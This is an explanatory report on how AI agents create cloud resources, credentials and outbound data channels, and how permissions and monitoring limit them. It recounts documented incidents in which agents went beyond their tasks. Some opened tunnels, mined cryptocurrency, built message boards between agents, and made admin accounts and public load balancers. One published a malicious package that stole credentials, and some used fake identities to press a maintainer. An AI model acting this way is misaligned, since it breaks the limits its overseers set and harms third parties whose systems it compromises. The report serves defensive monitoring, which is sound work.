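# Monitoring AI Agents That Create Cloud Resources and Outbound Data Channels

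## How an agent acts in a cloud account and what it can create there

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and networks over the internet. The customer sends a request, and the provider carries it out and bills the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest provider, and Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud work in much the same way. For most of the industry's history, the requests came from people or from scripts that people had written. They now also come from AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a cloud interface, to act over many steps, choosing each step as they go. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, called the agent "an important new customer" in December 2026. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* describes coding agents that already modify infrastructure, and sometimes whole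 environments.

An agent that can set up servers can also set up ones nobody requested, and it can open a route for data to leave the account. Whether anyone would notice depends on how clouds work, starting with the account.

### The account and its two planes

A cloud account holds everything the customer creates in it, including servers, databases, and buckets, which are named stores for files. AWS calls each of these things a resource and gives it a unique name that includes the account's number. By default, nothing in one account can access another, so a company can separate its live systems from its experiments by keeping them in different accounts, without writing any rules. Costs also accrue by account, so anyone who reads the invoice can find charges for a server that nobody remembers creating. Identities, such as users and roles, are also resources, so an account can fill up with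 new actors as well as new machines.

A customer creates, changes and deletes resources by sending requests to an interface called the control plane. Launching a server takes one request. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the control plane then finds a physical machine with spare capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The sender sees none of these steps. A bucket usually exists within a second or two, and a small server within a minute.

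One request can also create many resources from a single template. AWS's guide for incident investigators describes a human intruder who opened a session at 18:06:22 and, 50 seconds later, sent one request that created a set of servers for mining cryptocurrency. The intruder had a script ready, but a capable coding agent can write the template itself, so it can act as quickly without preparing in advance.

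The data plane covers the use of existing resources, such as reading a file from a bucket, writing to a disk, or sending a query to a database. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, every control-plane request in Azure's main public cloud goes to one web address, where Microsoft can apply the customer's rules to it, while data-plane requests go to a separate address for each resource. This makes the creation of resources easier to monitor than their use. Rules for one plane also may not apply to the other. For example, Microsoft describes a lock that stops users from deleting a database but not from deleting all the data in it.

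Existing Azure resources also keep working when the control plane is down. This independence is a problem for defenders because revoking an agent's permission to create resources does not stop the ones it has already created.

### Principals, credentials and roles

Every request is made under an identity called a principal, which may be a user, a role or a service account (an identity for a program). A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act as that principal. Identity and access management (IAM) controls what each principal may do. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request includes the action, the resource, the principal, and details such as the time, the source IP address and the client software. IAM denies the request unless a policy allows it.

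Much of the difficulty of monitoring agents comes from the fact that a request does not include the reason it was made. A request to create a bucket looks the same whether the user asked for the bucket, the agent decided a spare one would be useful, or a hostile instruction on a web page led the agent to create it.

AWS issues access keys that never expire and temporary credentials that expire after anything from a few minutes to several hours. The holder of temporary credentials can request new ones for as long as its permissions allow, so its access can outlast any one set of credentials. Roles provide temporary credentials, and AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role does not belong to one person but can be assumed for a session by anyone who needs it and has permission. A server can also have a role, and AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* notes that the role's credentials are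 then available to every application on the server. This includes an agent running there, even if the person who set up the server did not plan for one.

### What an agent can create

The most ordinary resource an agent creates is storage, such as a bucket, a disk, or a code repository. Anyone can download a file from a publicly shared bucket without AWS credentials, so a bucket can serve as an outbound channel, meaning any path by which something an agent writes can be read outside its intended environment. The agent only has to write a file to the bucket, without sending it anywhere outside the account.

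Credentials give their holder the power to act. An agent with the right permissions can create a key, token, user or role. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role and attaching a policy to it among IAM's control-plane actions. Investigators of human break-ins look for new users and keys early on, because these let an intruder return after the defenders have closed the original way in. An agent can leave the same kind of access open without anyone meaning harm. For example, it might run into a permissions error, create a long-term key to get past it, finish the job and leave the key in a configuration file. Anyone who reads the file can then use the key from anywhere to act as the principal it belongs to, and deleting the file does not cancel the key.

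Network endpoints let machines reach one another. A public address lets machines on the internet contact a server. A load balancer puts one address in front of several servers and spreads incoming traffic among them. A tunnel connects a machine inside a protected network to one outside it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies changing a load balancer's network settings as a control-plane action, so the change goes through the cloud's control-plane API. But a program on an existing server can sometimes open a tunnel without calling that API, using only the connections the server already has, so the cloud's record of new resources will not contain the tunnel.

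A new server comes with a disk, usually a network interface, and often a role's credentials. It can also keep running programs after the agent has stopped, so it may be the most consequential resource an agent can create.

Most of these objects outlast the agent's session because they belong to the account. After the agent stops and its temporary credentials expire, the bucket stays until someone deletes it, the load balancer keeps accepting traffic, and a long-term key stays valid until someone revokes it. Legitimate work needs this persistence, since a web service has to keep running after its engineer logs off. Shutting down an agent therefore doesn't remove what it created, which has to be cleaned up separately.

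### How an agent gets its access

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use a person's credentials. A coding assistant on an engineer's laptop, for example, uses whatever keys the engineer has configured. AWS's security guidance on agents warns that these are often administrator credentials, or shared roles with far more permissions than the agent needs. Such broad permissions were tolerable because a person used judgement before acting, but an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement.

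The convenience is still considerable, and providers are adding to it. In May 2026 AWS (2026) announced that its MCP Server was generally available. The server connects coding agents to AWS through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models tools. According to the launch post, one of its tools can call any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's existing credentials. The post gives as one reason for the product that coding agents, left to themselves, tend to write access policies far broader than necessary. So when an agent creates a role, the most likely fault is probably that the role works but grants far more permissions than it needs. AWS has since let agents connect with the same sign-in that people use for its web console.

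When an agent uses a person's credentials, it is harder to tell which of them acted. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), an AWS practitioner's blog post, discusses how an organisation's administrators can distinguish an engineer's activity from that of an agent running on the engineer's laptop. AWS's managed MCP servers help by adding a marker to each request they pass on. Requests that an agent makes through the ordinary command line bypass these servers and lack the marker.

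The alternative is to give the agent a role of its own. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosting service for agents, the customer chooses an execution role, and its permissions cover everything the agent does there unless the agent's code requests narrower credentials for a particular task. In December 2026 AWS previewed a separate verifiable identity for each agent. Several programs had often shared one role, so a break-in at one exposed the rest, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. Under the new system, an agent's token lasts at most one hour, and its certificate lasts 12 hours by default. Separate identities should make it much easier to tell which agent did what, but they do less to limit what an agent can do. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out that an agent under a broad role has all of that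 role's permissions, whatever label its identity carries.

Finally, the agent may work in a sandbox, a closed environment that the model's developer or another firm runs. The agent gets a disposable machine there and can access the customer's cloud account only if the customer supplies credentials. AWS's MCP Server, however, includes a sandbox for short scripts that has no network access but inherits the user's permissions and can call AWS operations. A script in it could therefore create a storage bucket if the user's permissions allow it.

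### Who can see what

Three parties can see what the agent does in a cloud account. The developer is the company that trained the model, the host is the company that runs the infrastructure on which the agent acts, and the customer is the person or organisation whose account it is.

When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the user's instructions, the model's output, and the commands the agent issues, but it sees only what the agent reads back from the cloud account. If the customer reaches the model through a cloud company's service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company handles the conversation and the developer may see little of it. The host sees the requests it carries out, traffic volumes, and charges, but generally doesn't know what the user asked for. The customer can see its own audit logs (the cloud's record of requests), its bills, and any transcript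 the agent's software keeps. It also knows what it wanted, which the developer and the host can learn only secondhand. The customer can't see inside the model or the host's systems, and it sees only as much of its own account as it has chosen to record.

Outsiders see far less. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They concluded that the public cannot access many of the most informative traces, including model telemetry and internal logs, and that the cloud providers and model vendors who can see the infrastructure traces are not the ones now watching for AI safety risks. Interviews seem a reasonable guide to who holds the records, but they are weak evidence for how well any detection method would work.

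One company can also fill more than one of these roles. A developer that runs the agent's sandbox is the host for everything that happens inside it, and holds both the conversation and the record of what the agent did there. If the agent acts in a customer's AWS account from that sandbox, AWS is the host for what it does in the account.

### An example: the test web service

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to deploy a test version of a web service in the company's AWS account, on a server the company already runs. The job needs one bucket for the service's files, one role that lets the service read that bucket, and one internal endpoint, an address reachable only from the company's network. The agent sends control-plane requests to create these resources and attach a policy to the role, then uploads the files through data-plane requests. The agent's developer may see the engineer's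 instruction and the agent's commands, AWS sees the requests, and the company can check all of this against what its engineer meant.

Now suppose that the next morning the account also contains a second bucket with a copy of the files, a long-term key, and a public address in place of the internal one. Each has an innocent explanation. The agent might have copied the files as a backup, created the key after an error with the role, and made the address public because it couldn't load the internal page from where it was running. But the engineer didn't ask for any of these things, which are still in the account, and the public address may expose the service to anyone who finds it.

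Permissions determine in advance which of these requests the cloud will carry out. Audit logs record who asked for what, when, from where and with what result. Egress controls restrict where traffic leaving a protected environment can go. Anomaly detection compares a principal's new activity with a baseline, a description of its normal activity, and raises an alert when the two differ.

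## When a creation is unauthorised, tested on documented incidents

The engineer in the example asked for a test version of a web service without mentioning a bucket, role or internal endpoint. The service needed all three, so the agent didn't exceed its instructions by creating them. Nobody asked for the second bucket, the long-term key or the public address either. The lack of a request isn't enough to make a creation unauthorised, because nobody mentions most of what a working agent creates.

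### Four kinds of creation

The easiest creations to judge are those an instruction names, such as the bucket in "make a bucket for the logs". Others, such as the web service's role, are unnamed but implied by the task, because a competent engineer doing the same job under the same rules would also have made them. An agent may also create harmless things that nobody asked for and the job did not need, such as a spare copy of some files in a private bucket. Some creations are forbidden by a rule that applies whatever the task. If the engineer's company bans long-term keys, the agent's key was forbidden even if the agent had a sensible use for it.

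A resource, credential or endpoint that an agent creates is unauthorised if the agent's task neither asks for it nor reasonably implies it, or if a rule forbids it. This includes harmless extras. A prohibition overrides a request, so if an engineer asks for a public bucket and company rules forbid public buckets, the bucket is unauthorised, though the fault lies with the engineer.

Calling an object unauthorised means only that somebody ought to be able to explain it, so even a harmless copy can be unauthorised. Investigating every spare folder would take up most of a security team's time, so how urgently the team needs an explanation depends on what the object can do. Calling a copy harmless is also partly a guess about the future, because a private copy becomes a leak as soon as someone shares the bucket.

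Outsiders can check two of these four kinds fairly well, because a program can compare a new bucket with the words of the instruction, or a new key with a written rule. There is no such text for deciding whether the task implied an object or the agent merely added it. The copied files are an example. An engineer about to change a live database would normally back it up first, so the copy is part of the job. If the files came from a repository that already keeps every version, the same copy has no purpose. The cloud receives an identical request in both cases. The difference is whether the job could reasonably have gone ahead without the copy, which depends on the team's habits and on what the engineer had in mind.

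Even the customer may not know the answer, because the engineer may never have thought about backups. One could check the agent's transcript, which often contains a reason for each step. That reason may well be true, but Anthropic's experience, described below, is a warning against relying on it.

The following incidents all began in training or testing, not in ordinary customers' accounts, and several took place with the usual safeguards switched off. They are good evidence of what agents can create without permission, but not of how often deployed agents do so.

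### ROME's tunnel and diverted processors

ROME is an open agent model for programming and other multi-step work. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a sandbox and rewards for success gradually change its behaviour. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by ROME's developers, reports in its section on safety data that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from their training servers. These included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

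The developers first took this for an ordinary security problem, perhaps a badly configured network rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address, which created a way to reach the machine from outside. The developers also found that processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency.

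They applied almost the same test as the definition above, writing that the prompts did not request these acts and the tasks did not require them within the limits the sandbox was meant to set. The tunnel is easy to classify as unauthorised because it meets both conditions and crossed a boundary that the developers thought they had in place.

The mining is harder to classify. The agent already had access to the processors for its tasks, so it misused existing resources rather than creating new ones. It was detected through its network traffic. A defender who watched only for new resources would have missed the mining, and probably the tunnel too, since a tunnel can be opened without involving the control plane.

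The developers' brief account gives no dates, number of runs or figure for the computing power used for mining, so outsiders cannot tell how long the tunnel was open before the firewall reacted. The best reason to believe the account is that records from two separate systems, the firewall and the training runs, match. The developers' explanation, that the acts were side effects of using tools under reinforcement learning, is less well supported. A tunnel might help an agent fetch something it needs, but it is hard to see how mining would have helped with any of its tasks.

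### What OpenAI's agents created between May and July 2026

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is a much fuller record of its own incident and includes a table of events timed to the minute in UTC. Most of the activity came from agents running an internal research model, but some agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Many of the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, in sandboxes that were meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could reach Artifactory, a software package store inside OpenAI's research network, and many workloads shared one credential for it.

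The first creations were short notes. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file its task depended on, so it left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The shared credential allowed this, and the agent exploited no flaw. Taken alone, the note was harmless, though nobody had asked for it. But other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, the agents were relying partly on information from the board to reach the internet through the store. An internal team observed the message-board activity at about that time, two weeks after the first note.

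Also on 26 May, agents in a separate research workload created resources outside OpenAI. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. These agents had some access to the web through a controlled cache. They found access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left publicly exposed. At 20:15 they sent a request to create a private repository on the platform. At 20:49 they deployed a small relay application there that could forward their requests to other sites. Five minutes later the relay forwarded its first request, a Google search for an identifier of the file they wanted. At 21:08 they deployed a second relay under another user's account.

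The outbound channel was working 39 minutes after the repository request. OpenAI's cloud account would have contained no new resource, because the objects were on another company's platform, under the names of that company's users. Hugging Face would have seen valid tokens used in the normal way. OpenAI did have a trace of the requests, because they passed through its web cache. OpenAI reports that the internal team also saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to, but it does not mention anyone noticing the repository or the relays that day.

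On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package store and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. Such accounts give an agent a lasting way back in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about network scanning the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation but let it continue. They found evidence of an unauthorised account only on 5 July, just under nine days after the first was created, while trying to recover the store after the agents' heavy use had made it unavailable. They also found unauthorised repositories and plug-ins (scripts that extend what the store can do). OpenAI took that copy of the store offline and built a new one. By 8 July agents had started another message board.

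On 9 July the agents began keeping material in an existing account on an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose credentials were already public. The agents uploaded a first software image at 18:59 and used the account until 13 July to hold data, more credentials and program files. A defender who looked only for new accounts would have missed this, so it makes more sense to count the objects an agent creates than the accounts. OpenAI's responders identified the account as a staging area while investigating the alert of 19 July. By 20 July, about eleven days after the first upload, they had found Hugging Face credentials among its files. Hugging Face had also found the account in its own investigation.

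Agents then broke into Hugging Face's production systems and created things there too. On 11 July they used a public dataset to send commands to the machines they had taken over and collect the results. On 12 July they created pods in two connected clusters. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes, a system for managing many machines together, runs programs. On 13 July they opened a draft change to a private code repository, which someone closed without merging. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its notice of 16 July, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dates the detection to earlier that week, so it took the company at most a few days. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

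On 19 July, the first alert came before the most serious creations in OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package store. Agents created a pod with deep access to its host machine at 16:35 and another administrator account at 16:48. They also used cloud credentials collected that day to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud environment, which OpenAI says may have exposed a limited part of its internal research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI gives the date the load balancers were created but not the hour. They probably also came after the alert, because OpenAI puts the theft of the cloud credentials at 14:43. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

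The load balancers were new, public resources in the company's own cloud, the clearest example in the incident of what the control plane exists to handle. They were plainly unauthorised, since an exercise in exploiting a test program could not imply permission to open the company's infrastructure to the internet. By 20 July OpenAI had put controls in place against creating more.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as a message board. OpenAI does not say that agents created all of these repositories, so the figure measures how far the channel had spread and only loosely how many repositories were new. The public timeline gives creation times for only three administrator accounts created by models, and two of those were in the copy of the store that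 OpenAI had taken offline on 5 July. At least 19 of the 22 removed accounts have no published creation time.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier activity that was still in the package store after the earlier runs had been stopped. They used it to regain administrator access.

The incident also tests the word "reasonably" in the definition. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task can reasonably imply only steps that someone could properly take to complete it, and if there are no such steps, the agent should stop or ask. If a task with no permitted solution implied whatever would produce an answer, a sufficiently hard task would authorise a break-in. Similarly, a builder who cannot finish a house within the planning rules should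 go back to the client rather than ignore the rules.

### Anthropic's evaluations and the problem of belief

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

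The incident with the most creations involved Claude Mythos 5. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried and failed to get a phone number to register an email address, then found a free provider that did not require a phone number. It opened the PyPI account, published the package, and set up a collection point to receive data from any machine that ran it.

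PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner. Claude obtained that company's credentials through the collection point and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic noticed only in its July review. It gives no date for the package but says the earliest of the three incidents took place in April, so the email account and the collection point went unnoticed for up to almost four months.

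In July, Anthropic took a fairly lenient view of whether these creations were unauthorised. It said that Claude had believed, arguably with good reason, that it was in a simulation, and it classed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, which are faults in the model's own aims and conduct. If everything Claude could reach had been part of the exercise, creating an email account and a malicious package might have been legitimate, since the exercise prescribed no method.

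In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. In its new assessment, Anthropic faulted the model for biased reasoning, in which it interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic added that Claude had published three versions of the package.

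The change rests largely on experiments in which Anthropic edited the evidence in the original transcript and re-ran the model from points within it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. In another test, separate copies of the model were given single results from the incident without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. These results make a sincere mistake less plausible as the whole explanation, but they do not establish what the model believed at the time. Anthropic calls its evidence from inside the model weak.

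If authorisation depended on the agent's belief, a defender would have to establish what the agent believed before classifying a bucket or an account. Anthropic had the full transcripts and access to the model's internal workings, and it still reversed its initial conclusion within weeks. An outside cloud customer would have far less evidence. It's better to judge the creation by the task people set, the rules that applied, and where the object actually was. The agent's belief still matters for deciding how to retrain it and how much blame the people who misconfigured the test deserve.

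Judged this way, the package was forbidden, because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner could have given permission to run hidden code on strangers' machines. Claude had reached a similar conclusion early in the run, reasoning that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The email account is less clear-cut. The provider had no obvious reason to see it as anything but an ordinary free account, and it was part of an attack only because of its place in the chain of steps.

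The September assessment also added a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January 2026. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no further case of similar or worse severity. That's reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but a transcript search can find only what its method can detect, as the first search showed by missing this incident.

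### Tests with the internet deliberately open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity challenge so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test and against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

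The worst sequence took place on GitHub, where an agent running Mythos 5 created several false identities and submitted a pull request containing malicious code. It used the identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The Record reports that the agent also posted endorsements from accounts it controlled. The maintainer refused the code.

Agents also sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and other things it had left behind. As in OpenAI's package store, later agents found and used what an earlier one had made.

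AISI had allowed the internet connection, so the agents did not break out of anything. It acknowledges that it had not told them not to use the connection this way or deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within scope. This only partly weakens the case that the agents ignored what their testers wanted, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

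The false identities were unauthorised anyway, because an agent that creates something on someone else's platform needs permission from the platform's owner as well as from the person who set the task. The same applies to the objects on Hugging Face and PyPI. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. A platform's rules can therefore forbid a creation even if the customer has never read them.

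AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Someone outside AISI had already become suspicious and publicly challenged the pull request by then, since the agent edited its earlier posts after the challenge and could have done so only while its run was still going.

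More than one model has behaved this way. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of a later OpenAI model in scenarios simulated entirely by other AI models, so its actions could have no real effects. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, and it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It is uncertain how closely behaviour in such simulations matches behaviour on the real internet, as Anthropic's difficulties with Mythos 5 suggest.

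UK AISI cites a Reuters report of 5 August 2026 that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express (September 2026) reported a similar case at Google in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI". The table below omits both cases because they involve breaking into a system rather than creating something in it.

### First traces and first notices

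In the table, the first trace is the earliest known record or dated sign of the object, whether or not anyone looked at it then. The first notice, which can come much later, is when a person or an automatic control first reacted.

The fastest known response to a created object came from PyPI, which removed the package it had received. On GitHub, too, people outside AISI judged the pull request on its contents. The organisations running the agents usually noticed something else first, such as odd traffic, an outage or unusual identity requests, and found the objects while investigating. Anthropic found its cases by rereading old transcripts after another company's disclosure.

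| Object | Place | First trace | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel opened by ROME | From an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address | Firewall alerts and training records, undated | Alibaba Cloud's firewall; delay unpublished |
| Notes between agents | OpenAI's package store | 12 May 2026, 17:06 | An internal OpenAI team, after about two weeks |
| Private repository and two relay applications | Hugging Face | 26 May, 20:15 to 21:08, in OpenAI's web-cache records | No dated notice of these objects; a team saw disallowed internet use at about that time |
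| Two administrator accounts | OpenAI's package store | 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | OpenAI's responders, after an outage; just under nine days |
| Stored images, data and credentials | An existing user's account at Organization 1 | 9 July, 18:59 | OpenAI's responders, after about eleven days; Hugging Face also found the account |
| Pods | Clusters connected to Hugging Face's systems | 12 July | Hugging Face detected the wider intrusion within a few days |
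| Public load balancers | OpenAI's cloud environment | 19 July, hour unpublished | OpenAI's responders, apparently by 20 July, following an alert about identity requests |
| Email account, PyPI account and collection point | Public internet services | Evaluation transcript, April 2026 or later | Anthropic's review of 23–24 July; up to nearly four months |
| Malicious package | PyPI | Evaluation transcript, April 2026 or later | PyPI's automatic security systems, after about an hour |
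| False identities and pull request | GitHub | Between 25 and 28 July | People outside AISI, at an unpublished time; AISI's monitoring on 28 July, after up to three days |

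## Limiting what an agent's identity may create

Several of the objects in that table existed for days or weeks before anyone reacted to them. Permissions take effect before an object is created. If an agent's principal is not allowed to create load balancers, the cloud provider rejects the request.

Telling the agent not to create a public endpoint is a much weaker control than IAM, which applies the same rules however long the session has run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that coding agents read before they start work. The software around the model had no control to enforce 84–96% of the security rules in those files. The paper also cites a test of compaction, in which that software replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the user's constraints, so an instruction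 like "keep it internal" may be gone from the agent's context by the time it sets up the endpoint.

### How the cloud decides

IAM's default refusal has one exception, the root user, which is the login that owns the account. Everyone else depends on policies. A policy is a short document listing actions, the resources they apply to and any conditions, and several kinds can bear on one request:

- Identity policies (*I*), attached to a user or role, grant permissions. If there are several, their grants add up.
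- A permissions boundary (*B*), also attached to a user or role, sets the most that the identity policies can grant. It grants nothing itself.
- A session policy (*S*) narrows one set of temporary credentials at the moment someone requests them.
- Organisation-wide limits (*O*) cover all the accounts a company places under them. Service control policies cap what principals in those accounts may do, and resource control policies cap what anyone may do to the resources there.

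Within one account, the requests that succeed are roughly

(*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) − *D*

where ∩ means overlap and *D* is everything that any policy explicitly denies. A boundary or session policy that nobody has set takes nothing away. AWS (2025) gives the order of the checks. AWS looks through all the policies for a denial first, and a single match ends the matter. It then looks for permission in the organisation-wide limits, the resource's own policy, the identity policies, the boundary and the session policy.

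The formula is only rough because a resource, such as a bucket or a stored password, can have its own policy that grants access to it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account, a grant from either the identity's policy or the resource's policy is normally enough. A role's boundary and session policy still limit what a resource's policy grants to the role, but a grant to one particular session of that role is limited only by organisation-wide limits and explicit denials. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Nikhil, whose boundary never mentions the service that stores secrets. He can still read a secret if the secret's own policy grants him access. But his boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, so he can't use that bucket even if its policy grants him access.

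This matters less for creating resources than for using them, because a bucket that doesn't exist yet has no policy of its own. But leaving an action out of a boundary is weaker than denying it, so anything an agent must never do needs an explicit denial.

Google Cloud combines the roles granted on the organisation, folder, project and resource. It checks deny policies first, and they override grants. Its principal access boundaries limit which resources a principal can reach, and organisation policies can forbid kinds of configuration, including long-lived keys for service accounts. Azure also combines roles inherited from higher levels. Customers can't create Azure's deny assignments directly, so a company that wants a general prohibition usually relies on Azure Policy, which can block a new resource because of its region or public address.

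### A policy for the test web service

Suppose the agent from the earlier example gets its own role. An engineer sets up the service's role and internal endpoint beforehand, which leaves the agent to create the storage and upload the files. Its identity policy could be this, with 111122223333 standing for the company's account number:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CreateTestBuckets",
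      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:CreateBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::test-web-*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "s3:LocationConstraint": "eu-west-1",
          "aws:RequestTag/project": "test-web"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "TagTestBuckets",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:TagResource",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::test-web-*",
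      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:RequestTag/project": "test-web" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "UploadFiles",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::test-web-*/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverCreate",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
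        "iam:CreateUser",
        "iam:CreateAccessKey",
        "iam:CreateServiceSpecificCredential",
        "ec2:AllocateAddress",
        "ec2:AssociateAddress",
        "elasticloadbalancing:CreateLoadBalancer"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent create a bucket if its name begins with "test-web-", it is in AWS's Irish region, and the request attaches the right tag. A request without the tag fails that condition, so AWS denies it by default. Creating a tagged bucket takes a second permission, according to AWS's *Creating general purpose buckets with tags*, and the second statement grants it. This permission has its own statement because the region condition, taken from AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon S3*, applies to bucket creation, and a tagging request has no region value to compare. AWS's *Using tags with S3 general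 purpose buckets* notes that the second permission also lets its holder tag existing buckets, so the tag doesn't prove that the agent made the bucket.

The account number in the third statement stops the agent from uploading data to a stranger's bucket. Ordinary bucket names come from one worldwide pool, so a stranger can own a bucket whose name begins with "test-web-". Without the condition, the agent's policy would allow uploads to that bucket if its owner accepted them. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* describes a related safeguard, bucket names reserved for a customer's own account. No other account can take such a name, even after the customer deletes the bucket. AWS provides a ready-made policy statement that denies requests that don't use the reserved names, which would be a sensible addition here.

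The fourth statement denies actions that nothing above it allows, so that they stay blocked if somebody later attaches a second, broader policy to the role. It can't list every way of exposing something to the internet, and AWS keeps adding services, so most of the protection comes from refusing by default any action the policy doesn't allow. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 real lists of forbidden shell commands, of which between 69.0% and 98.6% failed, depending on the kind of bypass. Cloud policies are harder to bypass than filters on command text because they match exact action names, but a list of prohibitions still omits whatever its author didn't think of.

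Under this policy, AWS would have refused to create two of the three objects found the next morning, the long-term key and the public address. It would have created the second bucket if the agent had given it a matching name and tag. The engineer could limit the agent to one bucket by replacing the asterisk with an exact name, since bucket names are unique. But that would also block a backup the job needed, because a policy can specify a name, a place or a number, but not whether the task calls for the object.

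Refused requests are also useful evidence, and a team that discards them as harmless can miss a warning. In one intrusion that AWS reconstructs from its logs, the first sign was a refused attempt to create a user at 15:53:49. By 17:25:48, about an hour and a half later, the intruder was using one of the account's AI models. An agent that is refused may likewise look for another way, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it needed an email address.

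### Attaching a role amounts to using it

The engineer in this example supplied the service's role. A more capable deployment agent would also launch the server and attach the role to it, which requires AWS's PassRole permission.

An agent that can use PassRole to attach a role to a server and can run a program there can do whatever the role can do, because all programs on a server share its role. AWS gives the example of Alice, who is not allowed to perform any storage actions. If she can pass a storage role to a service that runs jobs for her, the service performs those actions on her behalf.

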